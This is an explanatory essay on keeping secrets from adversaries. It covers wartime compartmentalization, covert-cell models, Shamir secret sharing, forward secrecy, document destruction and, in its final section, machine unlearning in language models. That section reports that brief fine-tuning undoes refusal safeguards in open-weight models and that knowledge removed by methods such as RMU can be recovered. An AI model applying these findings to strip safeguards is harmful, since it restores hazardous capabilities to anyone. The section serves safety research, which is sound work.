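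Los Alamos was also where the scientists had the most freedom to talk. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia, which the Nuclear Museum describes as an exception for the laboratory's top scientists. *Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, includes a memo in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between open exchange and Groves's rules. Fuchs needed much of what he gave away for his own work on the bomb's design, so the colloquia alone don't explain his leaks. Compartments reduce what an adversary can get from most members of an organization, but a few people have to understand how the parts fit together.

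### A secret too small to split

Some secrets cannot be divided among several people. Ultra was the Allied code word for intelligence from the enemy's best ciphers. Anyone who knew that the Allies could read those ciphers could give away the whole secret in one sentence. The British and American agreement on sharing this intelligence, which the War Department (1943) approved that June, warns that a single word from a prisoner could lose the source forever, on every front.

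The Allies therefore limited how many people knew about Ultra and how close those people came to the enemy. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which covered the Pacific and Asia, generally restricted Ultra to a few senior officers at the headquarters of armies and air forces. Officers who left such a post lost their access, and the regulations call it "highly undesirable" to move them anywhere the enemy might capture them. Commanders also had to ensure that the specialists who delivered Ultra were never required to risk capture. Under the 1943 agreement, American codebreakers in Britain could transfer only for very urgent reasons.

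Pilots flew over enemy territory, so briefing officers told them only what they needed for the mission and what aerial reconnaissance might have shown anyway. Orders to lower commands never gave the exact time or place of an enemy operation known only from Ultra.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the Allies would want both limits. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being captured and revealing it. The chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Cutting the list to 100 people reduces this to 9.5 percent. The chance is also 9.5 percent if all 1,000 stay on the list but are kept far enough from the front that each one's risk is 1 in 10,000.

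In practice the lists tended to grow. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a later review for the American board that oversaw communications intelligence, notes that commanders could ask to add recipients. Two more intelligence officers at the US Third Army received Ultra, as did four more officers at the Ninth Air Force.

People who knew about Ultra did not always stay out of reach either. On June 27, 1944, General Arthur Vanaman, the intelligence chief of the US Eighth Air Force, joined a bombing raid over France although he knew about Ultra. According to the American Air Museum's *Arthur W Vanaman*, an engine caught fire and four men jumped on the pilot's orders, but then the fire went out and the plane landed safely in Britain. Of the four, the Germans captured only Vanaman. They kept using the ciphers until the end of the war, so they evidently did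 not learn the secret from him. An ordinary interrogator has to suspect that a secret exists before asking about it, but a mind reader could have learned about Ultra from this one prisoner without suspecting anything beforehand.

### What each connection exposes

Members of a covert group also hold information about one another, such as names and addresses. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (2008) uses a mathematical model to work out how much of this information a terrorist group should let its members have.

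In the model, the adversary is the police, who catch each member directly with probability α. If a captured member has information about a colleague, the police extract it and catch the colleague too with probability γ. The group loses k for each member the police catch. It gains t for each member whom someone else in the group has information about, because people cooperate more reliably when a colleague could punish them for failing to.

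Suppose the group consists of two-person cells in which each member knows only the other. The police catch a given member directly with probability α. If they don't, which has probability 1 − α, they may still catch the partner, with probability α, and get the member's name, with probability γ. The member's total risk is therefore

α + α(1 − α)γ.

If α is 0.1, this risk rises from 0.10 when γ is 0 to 0.19 when extraction is perfect (γ is 1). But if ten members all know one another and γ is 1, one capture exposes everyone, and each member's risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

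The benefit of small cells depends on α. The table assumes perfect extraction.

| Chance of direct capture (α) | Risk alone | Risk in a cell of two | Risk the partner adds | Risk if ten all know one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The added risk, α(1 − α)γ, is greatest when α is one half and approaches zero as α nears 1, because a partner can't betray someone the police have already caught. Compartments therefore protect against an adversary with limited reach, however good it is at extraction. Small cells save most of the group from a mind reader that can read anyone but gets to only one member in ten, though they don't help if it reads everyone.

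The same formula determines whether two members should know each other. When everyone is equally likely to be caught, a cell is worthwhile only if t is greater than kγα(1 − α). If the group loses 100 with each capture and extraction is perfect, the expected loss from letting someone know about a member is 9 when α is 0.1, 25 when α is 0.5, and 9 again when α is 0.9, so a group that expects to lose nearly everyone gains little by keeping its members from knowing about each other.

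Police who want to discourage cooperation and who watch everyone equally should therefore never raise α above one half, because beyond that point trust adds less risk for the group. This result depends on the model's assumption that the police gain nothing from the arrests themselves, and few police forces would accept that assumption.

A group could instead have a leader who knows everyone but whom nobody else can identify. With ten members, an α of 0.1 and perfect extraction, the police catch 1.81 members on average, compared with 1.9 if the group forms five pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model adds up the losses, so the two arrangements are almost equal in it. But the chance of losing all ten members is one in ten with a leader and 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000, with pairs. A group that could rebuild from a few survivors should much prefer pairs.

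Someone still has to set up the pairs, and that person knows everyone. Baccara and Bar-Isaac mention an al-Qaeda strategist who proposed that cell-builders come from outside the area or leave on suicide missions as soon as they had built the cells.

The group may also change its structure in response to the interrogators. Suppose two members are hard to find, with an α of 0.05 each, and know about each other, while the others have an α of 0.08. An ordinary member must choose whether to confide in a hard-to-find member or another ordinary one. If γ is 0.5, the police reach the hard-to-find member, directly or through the partner, with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.074. That is less than 0.08, so the hard-to-find member is the safer choice. If γ rises to 1, the probability becomes 0.0975, and the ordinary members do better to confide in each other. The number of people who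 trust one another stays the same, but a captured hard-to-find member now knows fewer names. Baccara and Bar-Isaac conclude that harsher interrogation can produce more cells without reducing cooperation.

The model includes no data on real groups. It also assumes that direct captures are independent, but a single informer or a shared safe house could expose several pairs at once.

### When the right people don't know

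In the model, an organization loses t whenever it keeps two members apart. The Manhattan Project's scientists thought they were losing much more. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said the relevant facts were in different compartments, so nobody had realized that the project could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that compartmentalization was like working "with three hands tied behind your back".

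In June 1943, Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, agreed on what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could exchange. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and allowed them to pass on only what would help both laboratories. It excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago. Even Groves's scientific adviser worried that the rules might be too strict. British officials found that the Americans also used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from an ally.

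Groves claimed instead that the policy improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". Nobody can test Szilard's figure of eighteen months, since that would require running the project again without compartments. The judgment of James Franck, another of the project's physicists, is more persuasive because it went against his own preferences. In September 1945 he conceded that the army had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said that it had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

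A need-to-know rule assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will need a fact, and it works well only when they can. This is easier in a factory than in an investigation, where nobody knows yet which facts belong together. The 9/11 Commission found that the assumption had failed badly.

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes how the CIA followed two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. The agency knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the government's watchlist until August 2001. The FBI then began to look for Mihdhar, but one of its analysts told an agent on a related criminal case that rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations barred him from joining the search. The Commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood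 those rules. On September 11, both men were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

Sharing information would not necessarily have stopped the attacks. Some FBI witnesses told the Commission that even if agents had found Mihdhar, they could only have followed him onto the plane. But the Commission thought the FBI could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the earlier case, and that detaining them might have derailed the plot.

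The September 11 attackers also compartmentalized their plan. In a video that the US government released in December 2001, Osama bin Laden said that the men who carried out the operation knew they would die in it but did not learn what it was until shortly before they boarded the planes. Compartments suit this kind of plan because the planners can know in advance who needs each fact and when.

The Commission noted that agencies punished officials for disclosing too much but seldom rewarded them for sharing. It recommended that the government replace its "need to know" culture with a "need to share" culture, and agencies opened many of their files to one another. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. The cables were on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use, partly because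 the State Department had wanted to share more after 2001. Many officials blamed the leak on wider sharing, and the department disconnected its cable database from the network.

The leak is a stronger reason to limit copying than to limit sharing. An analyst may need to look up any one of the 250,000 cables, since nobody knows in advance which will matter, but no analyst needs to copy them all. A system that let people search everything but blocked large downloads would have kept most of the benefit the Commission wanted. It would give less protection against a mind reader than against a leaker, because a mind reader could learn whatever each analyst had looked up, though not the cables nobody had read.

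In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator, copied a large number of files from the National Security Agency. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for system administrators. Under such a rule, one administrator may know how to reach the files but can't do so alone. The rule divides access to the files without dividing any information, so an adversary who can impersonate one administrator still needs the other.

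### Splitting a secret with mathematics

Locks can enforce a similar rule for larger groups, but they become unwieldy. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that those five can't open but any of the other six can. Eleven people can form 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist needs a key to the lock for every group they don't belong to, which is 252 keys.

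Adi Shamir's method of secret sharing uses arithmetic instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so a secret that takes three shares to recover can be encoded as the height at which a random parabola crosses the vertical axis. Each share is another point on the parabola.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it.

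1. The dealer, who divides the secret, chooses a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of people, such as 13. All results are remainders after division by 13.
2. The dealer picks two random numbers from 0 to 12, say 10 and 5, and forms the expression 7 + 10x + 5x².
3. The first person gets its value at x = 1, the second its value at x = 2, and so on. The five shares are 9, 8, 4, 10 and 0.
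4. The dealer destroys the expression and the original secret.

The first three people can recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. This gives 27 − 24 + 4, or 7. Any other three people can do the same with different multipliers.

If an adversary has only the first two shares, the same sum gives 3 plus the unknown third share. That share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12, so the secret could also be any number from 0 to 12, and knowing the two shares doesn't make any of these numbers more likely. Shamir's method therefore gives information-theoretic security, as Shannon's perfectly secret cipher does.

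Splitting helps only if the adversary is unlikely to get enough shares. Suppose it captures each holder independently with probability α and extracts everything that person knows. With three shares out of five, the secret falls if the adversary captures three, four or all five holders, which has probability

10α³(1 − α)² + 5α⁴(1 − α) + α⁵.

The last column of the table gives the opposite danger, that the owner loses the secret because shares disappear in fires, deaths or accidents.

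| Arrangement | Secret falls if α = 0.2 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 0.9 | Owner loses it if each holder's copy or share has a 10% chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Five full copies | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |
| Any three of five shares | 0.058 | 0.50 | 0.991 | 0.009 |
| All five shares | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Against a weak adversary, the three-of-five split reduces the chance of theft from 0.20 with a single holder to 0.058, and the chance of accidental loss from 0.10 to 0.009. The advantage against theft disappears when α reaches one half. At 0.9, the adversary gets the secret with probability 0.991, compared with 0.90 for a single holder, because it can fail with two people and still succeed. Requiring all five shares is safer against theft at any α below 1, but then losing any one share destroys the secret.

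In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research announced that it could not read the results of its own election, because decrypting them required keys from all three trustees and one trustee had lost theirs. It held the election again, this time allowing any two of the three keys to decrypt the results.

The calculations assume that capturing one holder doesn't help the adversary capture the others. If all five holders know who the others are, and the adversary can find anyone whose name it learns, capturing one holder leads it to all five shares. With an α of 0.2, the adversary then gets the secret with probability 0.67, which is no better than giving everyone a full copy. Holders should therefore not know one another's names, but someone must still be able to call them together. A list of names would be an obvious target. A public notice asking holders to come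 forward avoids the list, but lets the adversary watch who turns up.

Splitting the secret also makes it pointless to threaten a single holder for it, but any three of the five holders can block the others by refusing to take part. Shamir notes that an organization can set how many people it takes to act, and how many it takes to block action, by choosing how many shares to issue and how many to require.

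Some people can also have more shares than others. In Shamir's example, signing a company's checks takes three shares. Each executive holds one, each vice-president two, and the president three. The president can therefore sign alone, which is convenient but means that an adversary needs to capture only the president.

Most uses of a divided secret also require putting it back together. In the same example, the executives insert cards into a machine, which rebuilds the company's signature key, signs the check and destroys the key. The machine holds no key between signatures, but an adversary who can read it while it signs gets the whole key. Later methods, called threshold signatures, let each holder compute part of a signature from their own share, so the key never exists in one place.

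A thief can also collect shares over time. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing any given share, and the holders don't notice. After five years, the thief has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, chance of having a particular share and about a 33 percent chance of having at least three of the five. Shamir's remedy is to issue new shares of the same secret from a new random curve. Shares from different curves cannot be combined, so the thief has to start again. If the holders do this every year, the chance that the thief rebuilds the secret within five years falls to about 4 percent.

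This works only if the holders give up their old shares. Three people who keep theirs can still rebuild the secret, and so can anyone who captures them. Shamir likewise notes that when an executive leaves the company, his share is gone only once he has made it "completely inaccessible, even to himself".

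## Erasing records and keys

Erasure has to happen before the adversary arrives, and it must leave nothing from which the secret can be reconstructed. An executive who gives up his share of a company's signature key, for example, has to meet both conditions when he destroys it. Computers can meet the first by erasing keys within seconds of using them. The second is harder, because the adversary may already have a recording of the messages or a bag of shredded paper.

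### Keys that last for one conversation

Websites used to protect every conversation with the same long-term private key. The visitor's browser chose a session key for each conversation and encrypted it so that only the site's private key could unlock it. An adversary could record the traffic for years without being able to read it, then seize the server, take the private key and unlock every session key in the recording.

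Forward secrecy prevents this by using the long-term key only for signatures. The toy version of Diffie and Hellman's exchange works as follows.

1. Each party picks a random temporary secret (6 and 15) and computes from it a number to send (8 and 19).
2. Each signs that number with a long-term key, so the other can tell who sent it.
3. Each combines their own secret with the other's number. Both get 2, from which they derive the session key.
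4. They encrypt their messages with the session key.
5. When they finish, both erase the temporary secrets, the 2 and the session key.

An adversary who seizes both devices the next day gets the long-term keys and can use them to impersonate the owners from then on. The adversary also gets any messages the owners saved in readable form and the keys to any conversation still open, but nothing that can decrypt a recording of an earlier one. If a server handles 1,000 half-hour conversations a day for three years, an adversary who records them all and then seizes the server can decrypt all 1,095,000 under the older method, but only the 21 or so in progress with forward secrecy.

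This defense assumes that the server erases its keys. Many servers saved work by reusing temporary secrets or by keeping a key that let returning visitors resume a conversation. In *Measuring the Security Harm of TLS Crypto Shortcuts* (2016), Springall, Durumeric and Halderman found that an adversary who seized the server could decrypt connections up to 24 hours old for 38 percent of the popular secure websites they studied, and up to 30 days old for 10 percent.

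### What a recording preserves

An adversary who recorded the toy exchange has the numbers 8 and 19. Both parties have since erased 6, 15 and 2. The adversary raises 5 to the power of 1, 2, 3 and so on, keeping the remainder after division by 23 each time, and gets 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and then 8. The first party's secret was therefore 6. Raising 19 to the sixth power and taking the remainder gives 2, so the adversary has the erased key without touching either device. With real keys, the adversary would need a mathematical shortcut, but the result would be the same.

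A one-time pad extends Shannon's perfectly secret cipher from a single digit to a whole message by adding a fresh random digit from the pad to each digit. Someone who intercepts 40718 learns only that the message had five digits. After both sides burn their copies of the page they used, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the intercepted digits.

| What the adversary has | Older method | Forward secrecy | One-time pad |
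|---|---|---|---|
| A recording, then the devices or pads | Reads everything | Reads nothing | Reads nothing |
| A recording, then a solution to the mathematical problem | Reads everything | Reads everything | Reads nothing |
| A copy of the devices or pads, then a recording | Reads everything | Reads nothing, unless it impersonates someone | Reads messages that use the copied pages |

The last row shows the pad's disadvantage. Someone has to deliver it and guard it until both sides need it, perhaps for months, and a burglar can photograph it in that time. A burglar can't copy a temporary secret in advance because it does not exist until the conversation starts.

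Burning a pad also achieves nothing if another message uses the same page. In 1942, Soviet printers produced about 35,000 duplicate pages. Adding the pad digit 6 to the message digits 3 and 8 gives 9 and 4 (the last digit of 14). Subtracting one result from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the messages. In the Venona project, American codebreakers used such overlaps to read at least part of about 3,000 messages, which helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos.

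### What the December 2026 findings leave open

On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the announcement referred to the weaknesses they had found.

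These weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers and which rely on different mathematics. The two companies did not disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses break them completely or only undermine some of their assumptions.

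Whether erasing keys protects old conversations depends on which standards are affected. If the weakness is in a method for signing, an adversary may be able to impersonate people in future but can't recover an old session key. If it is in a method for agreeing on keys, recordings of old conversations may become readable even if both sides erased their keys carefully. Outsiders can't yet tell which kind of method is affected.

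The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". Newer encryption standards can't protect messages that have already been collected. Suppose a company switches to the newer standards in mid-2027, its messages stay sensitive for ten years, and at the start of 2031 an adversary learns to recompute its old session keys. The adversary can then read six and a half years of still-sensitive messages, sent between the start of 2021 and the switch.

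The newer standards also depend on problems that someone may eventually solve. Anthropic found a way to weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures. The method is not a practical attack, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in both standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Johnson notes that the NSA has not announced any plan to abandon ML-KEM.

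In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at codebreaking than during a change of standards, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is a hypothetical world in which some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but strangers can't agree on a key over an open line. Two people who had already met and shared a random key could still have forward secrecy there. After each message, both would run the key through such a function, keep the result as the next key and erase the old one.

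The US government has also tried to limit what AI companies learn. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, states that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. No one can steal an attack from a company that never discovered it. But one of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that such research gives defenders time to act by finding weaknesses early.

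### Destroying paper and machines

On March 27, 1943, Dutch resistance members dressed as policemen entered Amsterdam's population registry, which the German occupiers used to find Jews and detect forged identity cards. They sedated the guards, piled the record cards on the floor, soaked them in benzene and set off explosives. Sympathetic firefighters arrived late and used extra water to ruin more cards. The attack destroyed only about 15 percent of the records, and the Germans executed 12 of those involved.

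The attack also came late, when the Germans had controlled the registry for almost three years and had been deporting Jews from the Netherlands since the previous July. An office in The Hague held copies of identity card records for the whole country, so officials could still check many forgeries. British aircraft bombed that office in April 1944, burning much of the archive and killing about 60 people.

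Staff at the US embassy in Tehran destroyed documents as militants stormed the building on November 4, 1979. They shredded some of them into long strips. The militants kept the strips, and teams that included carpet weavers pieced many pages back together. The Iranians published these pages in dozens of volumes, along with documents the staff had not managed to shred.

Shredding paper only makes the information on it laborious to recover, so it resembles erasing a key that an adversary can recompute. Burning the paper and scattering the ash leaves nothing to reassemble. If a shredder cuts 1,000 pages into 30 strips each, finding each strip's right-hand neighbor means searching about 900 million ordered pairs. People can narrow the search by sorting the strips by paper and typeface, but a computer that compares a million pairs a second can check them all in 15 minutes. In 2011 the US military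 research agency DARPA offered a prize for reassembling five documents that had been shredded into more than 10,000 pieces, and the winning team needed about a month.

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The crew had less than an hour to destroy the plane's secrets and had not been properly trained to do it. They threw some material out of the plane, attacked equipment with an axe and poured coffee into computers. A US damage assessment, which The Intercept published in 2017, found that cryptographic keys, intelligence manuals and the names of NSA employees had survived. China also learned that the United States could track its submarines by their signals.

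The Americans could replace the keys, but this protected only future messages. Anyone who had recorded earlier messages could still read them with the captured keys, unless the messages had forward secrecy. This is a reason to destroy keys first, even though they are easier to replace than manuals. Employees' names are harder to protect, since an agency can't quickly replace its staff's identities.

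### A password its owner cannot state

A crew that burns its codebook cannot choose to forget what it remembers of the contents. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues tried to train people to remember a password they could use but not state. Their method relies on implicit learning, the kind that lets people ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

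The trainee plays a computer game in which circles fall down six columns, each with its own key, and must press the right key as each circle reaches the bottom. The game adjusts its speed so that the trainee succeeds about 70 percent of the time. It contains a hidden sequence of 30 keys in which every ordered pair of different keys appears exactly once, so the trainee can't pick up the sequence just by noticing common keys or pairs.

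In each stretch of training, the secret sequence appears three times, followed by 18 circles from a random sequence. The whole session has 3,780 circles and takes 30 to 45 minutes. To prove their identity later, the person plays for another five or six minutes while the game mixes the secret sequence with two unfamiliar ones. The person passes if they do sufficiently better on the secret sequence than on the other two.

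There are about 248 billion possible sequences, which makes the password as strong as 38 random binary digits. An attacker testing one guess every five minutes would need 1.2 million years on average. But a computer testing a billion guesses a second could try them all in about four minutes, so the password is useful at a guarded door but not for encrypting a file.

In the first experiment, the 35 participants pressed the right key 79.2 percent of the time on the secret sequence and 70.6 percent on unfamiliar ones. The difference was clear in only 25 individuals, so the test would need to be more reliable before anyone could use it. Other participants still showed some knowledge of their sequences one or two weeks later.

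The participants also had some awareness of the secret. In the later journal version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, they rated the secret sequence 6.5 out of 10 for familiarity, compared with 5.15 for unfamiliar sequences. This feeling is too weak for anyone to write out 30 keys. But conscious knowledge often contaminates tests of implicit learning in healthy people, according to *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*.

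Bojinov and colleagues assume that the attacker may capture trained people and force them to reveal whatever they can, but must then take the test in person while a guard watches for hidden electronics. The method fails if the attacker can make a trained person take the test instead. A kidnapper who holds an employee's family could force the employee to take it, and the guard would see a genuine employee pass.

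An attacker could also make a captive play the game and watch for sequences that the captive plays unusually well. In a third experiment, participants played sequences built from the shortest fragments that could reveal the secret, and showed no reliable knowledge of them. There are only 150 possible fragments of three keys, and 720 of four. Bojinov and colleagues conclude that the secret resists this attack until the attacker correctly guesses longer fragments. An adversary with months of access to a captive might do that.

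An adversary who can read machines wouldn't need the captive, because the computer that runs the test has to store the secret sequence. A perfect mind reader could also find it in the trained person's brain, because the person still holds the information even though they can't put it into words. They therefore lack the protection that ignorance gives a shop clerk who never knew the safe's combination.

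### Data that nobody collects

The Amsterdam registry was dangerous partly because Dutch municipalities had long recorded people's religion. The French census had stopped asking about it in 1872. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter in France. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) links the difference partly to the Dutch registration system, although the two occupations differed in many other ways. Even without census data on religion, the authorities in occupied France ordered Jews to register in 1940, and the Paris police built a card index from the results.

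Like Signal, Mullvad can't be forced to hand over customer records it never made. The Swedish company hides its customers' internet addresses by passing their traffic through its own servers. It identifies each account by a number, doesn't ask for a name or email address, and keeps no logs of what customers do. In April 2023, at least six police officers came to its office in Gothenburg with a warrant to seize computers containing customer data. By the company's account, the staff explained that no such data existed, and the officers left with nothing after consulting the prosecutor.

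A service that keeps no records today may be able to start keeping them. In 2021, a Swiss order required the encrypted email provider Proton to record the internet address of a French climate activist. Proton could not decrypt the activist's messages, but it could comply with the order because its servers received the address whenever the activist logged in. Mullvad's servers also handle a customer's address for as long as the customer is connected, although the company does not store it. An adversary who could read those servers could get the address during the connection, even if no log existed.

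## Removing knowledge from AI models

An adversary who wants addresses from Mullvad's servers must first gain access to the servers, but the developer of an open-weight model gives the whole model to anyone who wants to query or retrain it. Anyone with a copy can also record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, and taking down the download page doesn't remove copies already downloaded.

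Most developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. The models still have the dangerous knowledge, and a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, can undo the refusals. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters slightly after a small batch of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps or fewer were consistently enough to undo the existing protections for open-weight models.

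Machine unlearning and data filtering are meant to leave the model with nothing to guard.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning began as a way to protect privacy. If a patient asks a hospital to delete a medical record, deleting the file may not be enough, because a model trained on the record may have memorized it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) set a strict standard for removing it from the model. Training involves chance, such as random starting values, so the same data can produce many models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch without the record. An adversary who examined the resulting model could then learn nothing about the record.

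Retraining from scratch meets this standard but takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training).

1. Divide the records at random into 20 shards of 50,000, and train a separate model on each.
2. Feed each shard to its model in 50 slices of 1,000 records, saving a copy of the model before each new slice.
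3. To answer a question, let the 20 models vote.
4. To remove a record, go back to the copy saved before the slice that contained it, and train that one model again from there.

Bourtoule and colleagues divided the training data into shards and trained a separate model on each, so that removing a record requires retraining only the model that saw it. With 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices, they removed eight records from a system that models shopping habits 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task that involves recognizing images, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points.

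SISA is better for removing a few scattered records than a whole subject. Sixty random records would fall in about 19 of the 20 shards, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard. Material on dangerous biology appears in many thousands of documents, so removing it would mean retraining all 20 models.

Approximate unlearning instead alters the finished model so that it resembles one trained without the data. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, give a common way to measure the resemblance. Suppose that retraining from scratch produces a model with some property with probability P, and unlearning does so with probability Q. The two are close enough if, for every property,

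e^(−ε) × (P − δ) ≤ Q ≤ e^ε × P + δ.

When ε and δ are both zero, P equals Q and the unlearning is exact. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, Q can differ from P by at most about 10 percent. Proofs that a method meets this standard rely on assumptions that may fail for complex models. The usual methods for language models have no such proofs, so researchers have to test whether they worked.

### How RMU works

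Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a method from 2024 that is still among the most widely used, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). It came out of work on a test of hazardous knowledge, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The test's creators chose topics close to weapons of mass destruction so that the questions themselves would give little help to an attacker. The questions are multiple-choice with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent on average.

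A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about that token so far. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text and leaves other activations unchanged.

1. Collect a forget set, such as research papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set, such as Wikipedia articles.
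2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
3. Choose a layer, a random direction u and a size c. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, u is a list of random numbers scaled to have length 1.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the goal.

The loss has two parts, each averaged over the tokens in its set:

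L = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖².

Here h is a token's activation in the model being changed, h₀ is the same token's activation in the frozen copy, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The first part pulls the activation of every hazardous token toward the same random point. The second part penalizes any change to the activations of harmless text, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

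In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the scaling factor c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activation (3, 1) adds its squared distance from the target, 3² + 7² = 58, to the loss. A harmless token whose activation has drifted from (2, 5) to (2, 4) has a squared distance of 1, which is multiplied by the weight α, here 20, and adds 20. The total loss is 78, and training lowers it by moving the first activation toward (6, 8) and the second back toward (2, 5).

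The method measures the loss at one layer, but *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) notes that training can also change earlier layers that feed into it. If the training succeeds, the model's internal representations of hazardous tokens are all nearly alike from that layer on, so the later layers receive little information for producing an answer.

RMU lowers the scores. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a seven-billion-parameter model that scored 64.4 percent on the biology questions. After RMU, it scored 29.9 percent, not far above guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

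### Gone or only suppressed

A model that still holds the answers but no longer gives them would also score low. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the removal should ideally also withstand attempts at extraction, unfamiliar situations such as questions in another language, and small amounts of fine-tuning, but unlearning methods often fail to achieve this.

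*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines precisely what it means to remove a fact from a model. For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its parameters should be the same, apart from chance, as they would have been if the answer were 1949. The paper writes this as I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of parameters after unlearning, and I is the amount of information that one gives about the other. This condition has the same form as Shannon's perfect secrecy, because reading the parameters doesn't change an adversary's odds for 1948 and 1949.

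Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it experimentally. They gathered facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five groups, fine-tuned the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. The fine-tuning data didn't include the fifth group's answers, so any that the model recovered must still have been in its parameters after unlearning.

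Deeb and Roger compared the unlearned model's score after fine-tuning with the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. The unlearned model reached at least 88 percent of the original's score with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and on three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. Much of the removed knowledge came back even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent.

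Two checks support their reading. A model that had never seen a list of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on some of them after fine-tuning on the others, so the fine-tuning wasn't supplying the answers. They also taught a model birthdays in the first half of its layers and then made it unlearn them only in the second half, so they knew the knowledge was still present. Its score fell to 35 percent after unlearning and returned to 83 percent after fine-tuning.

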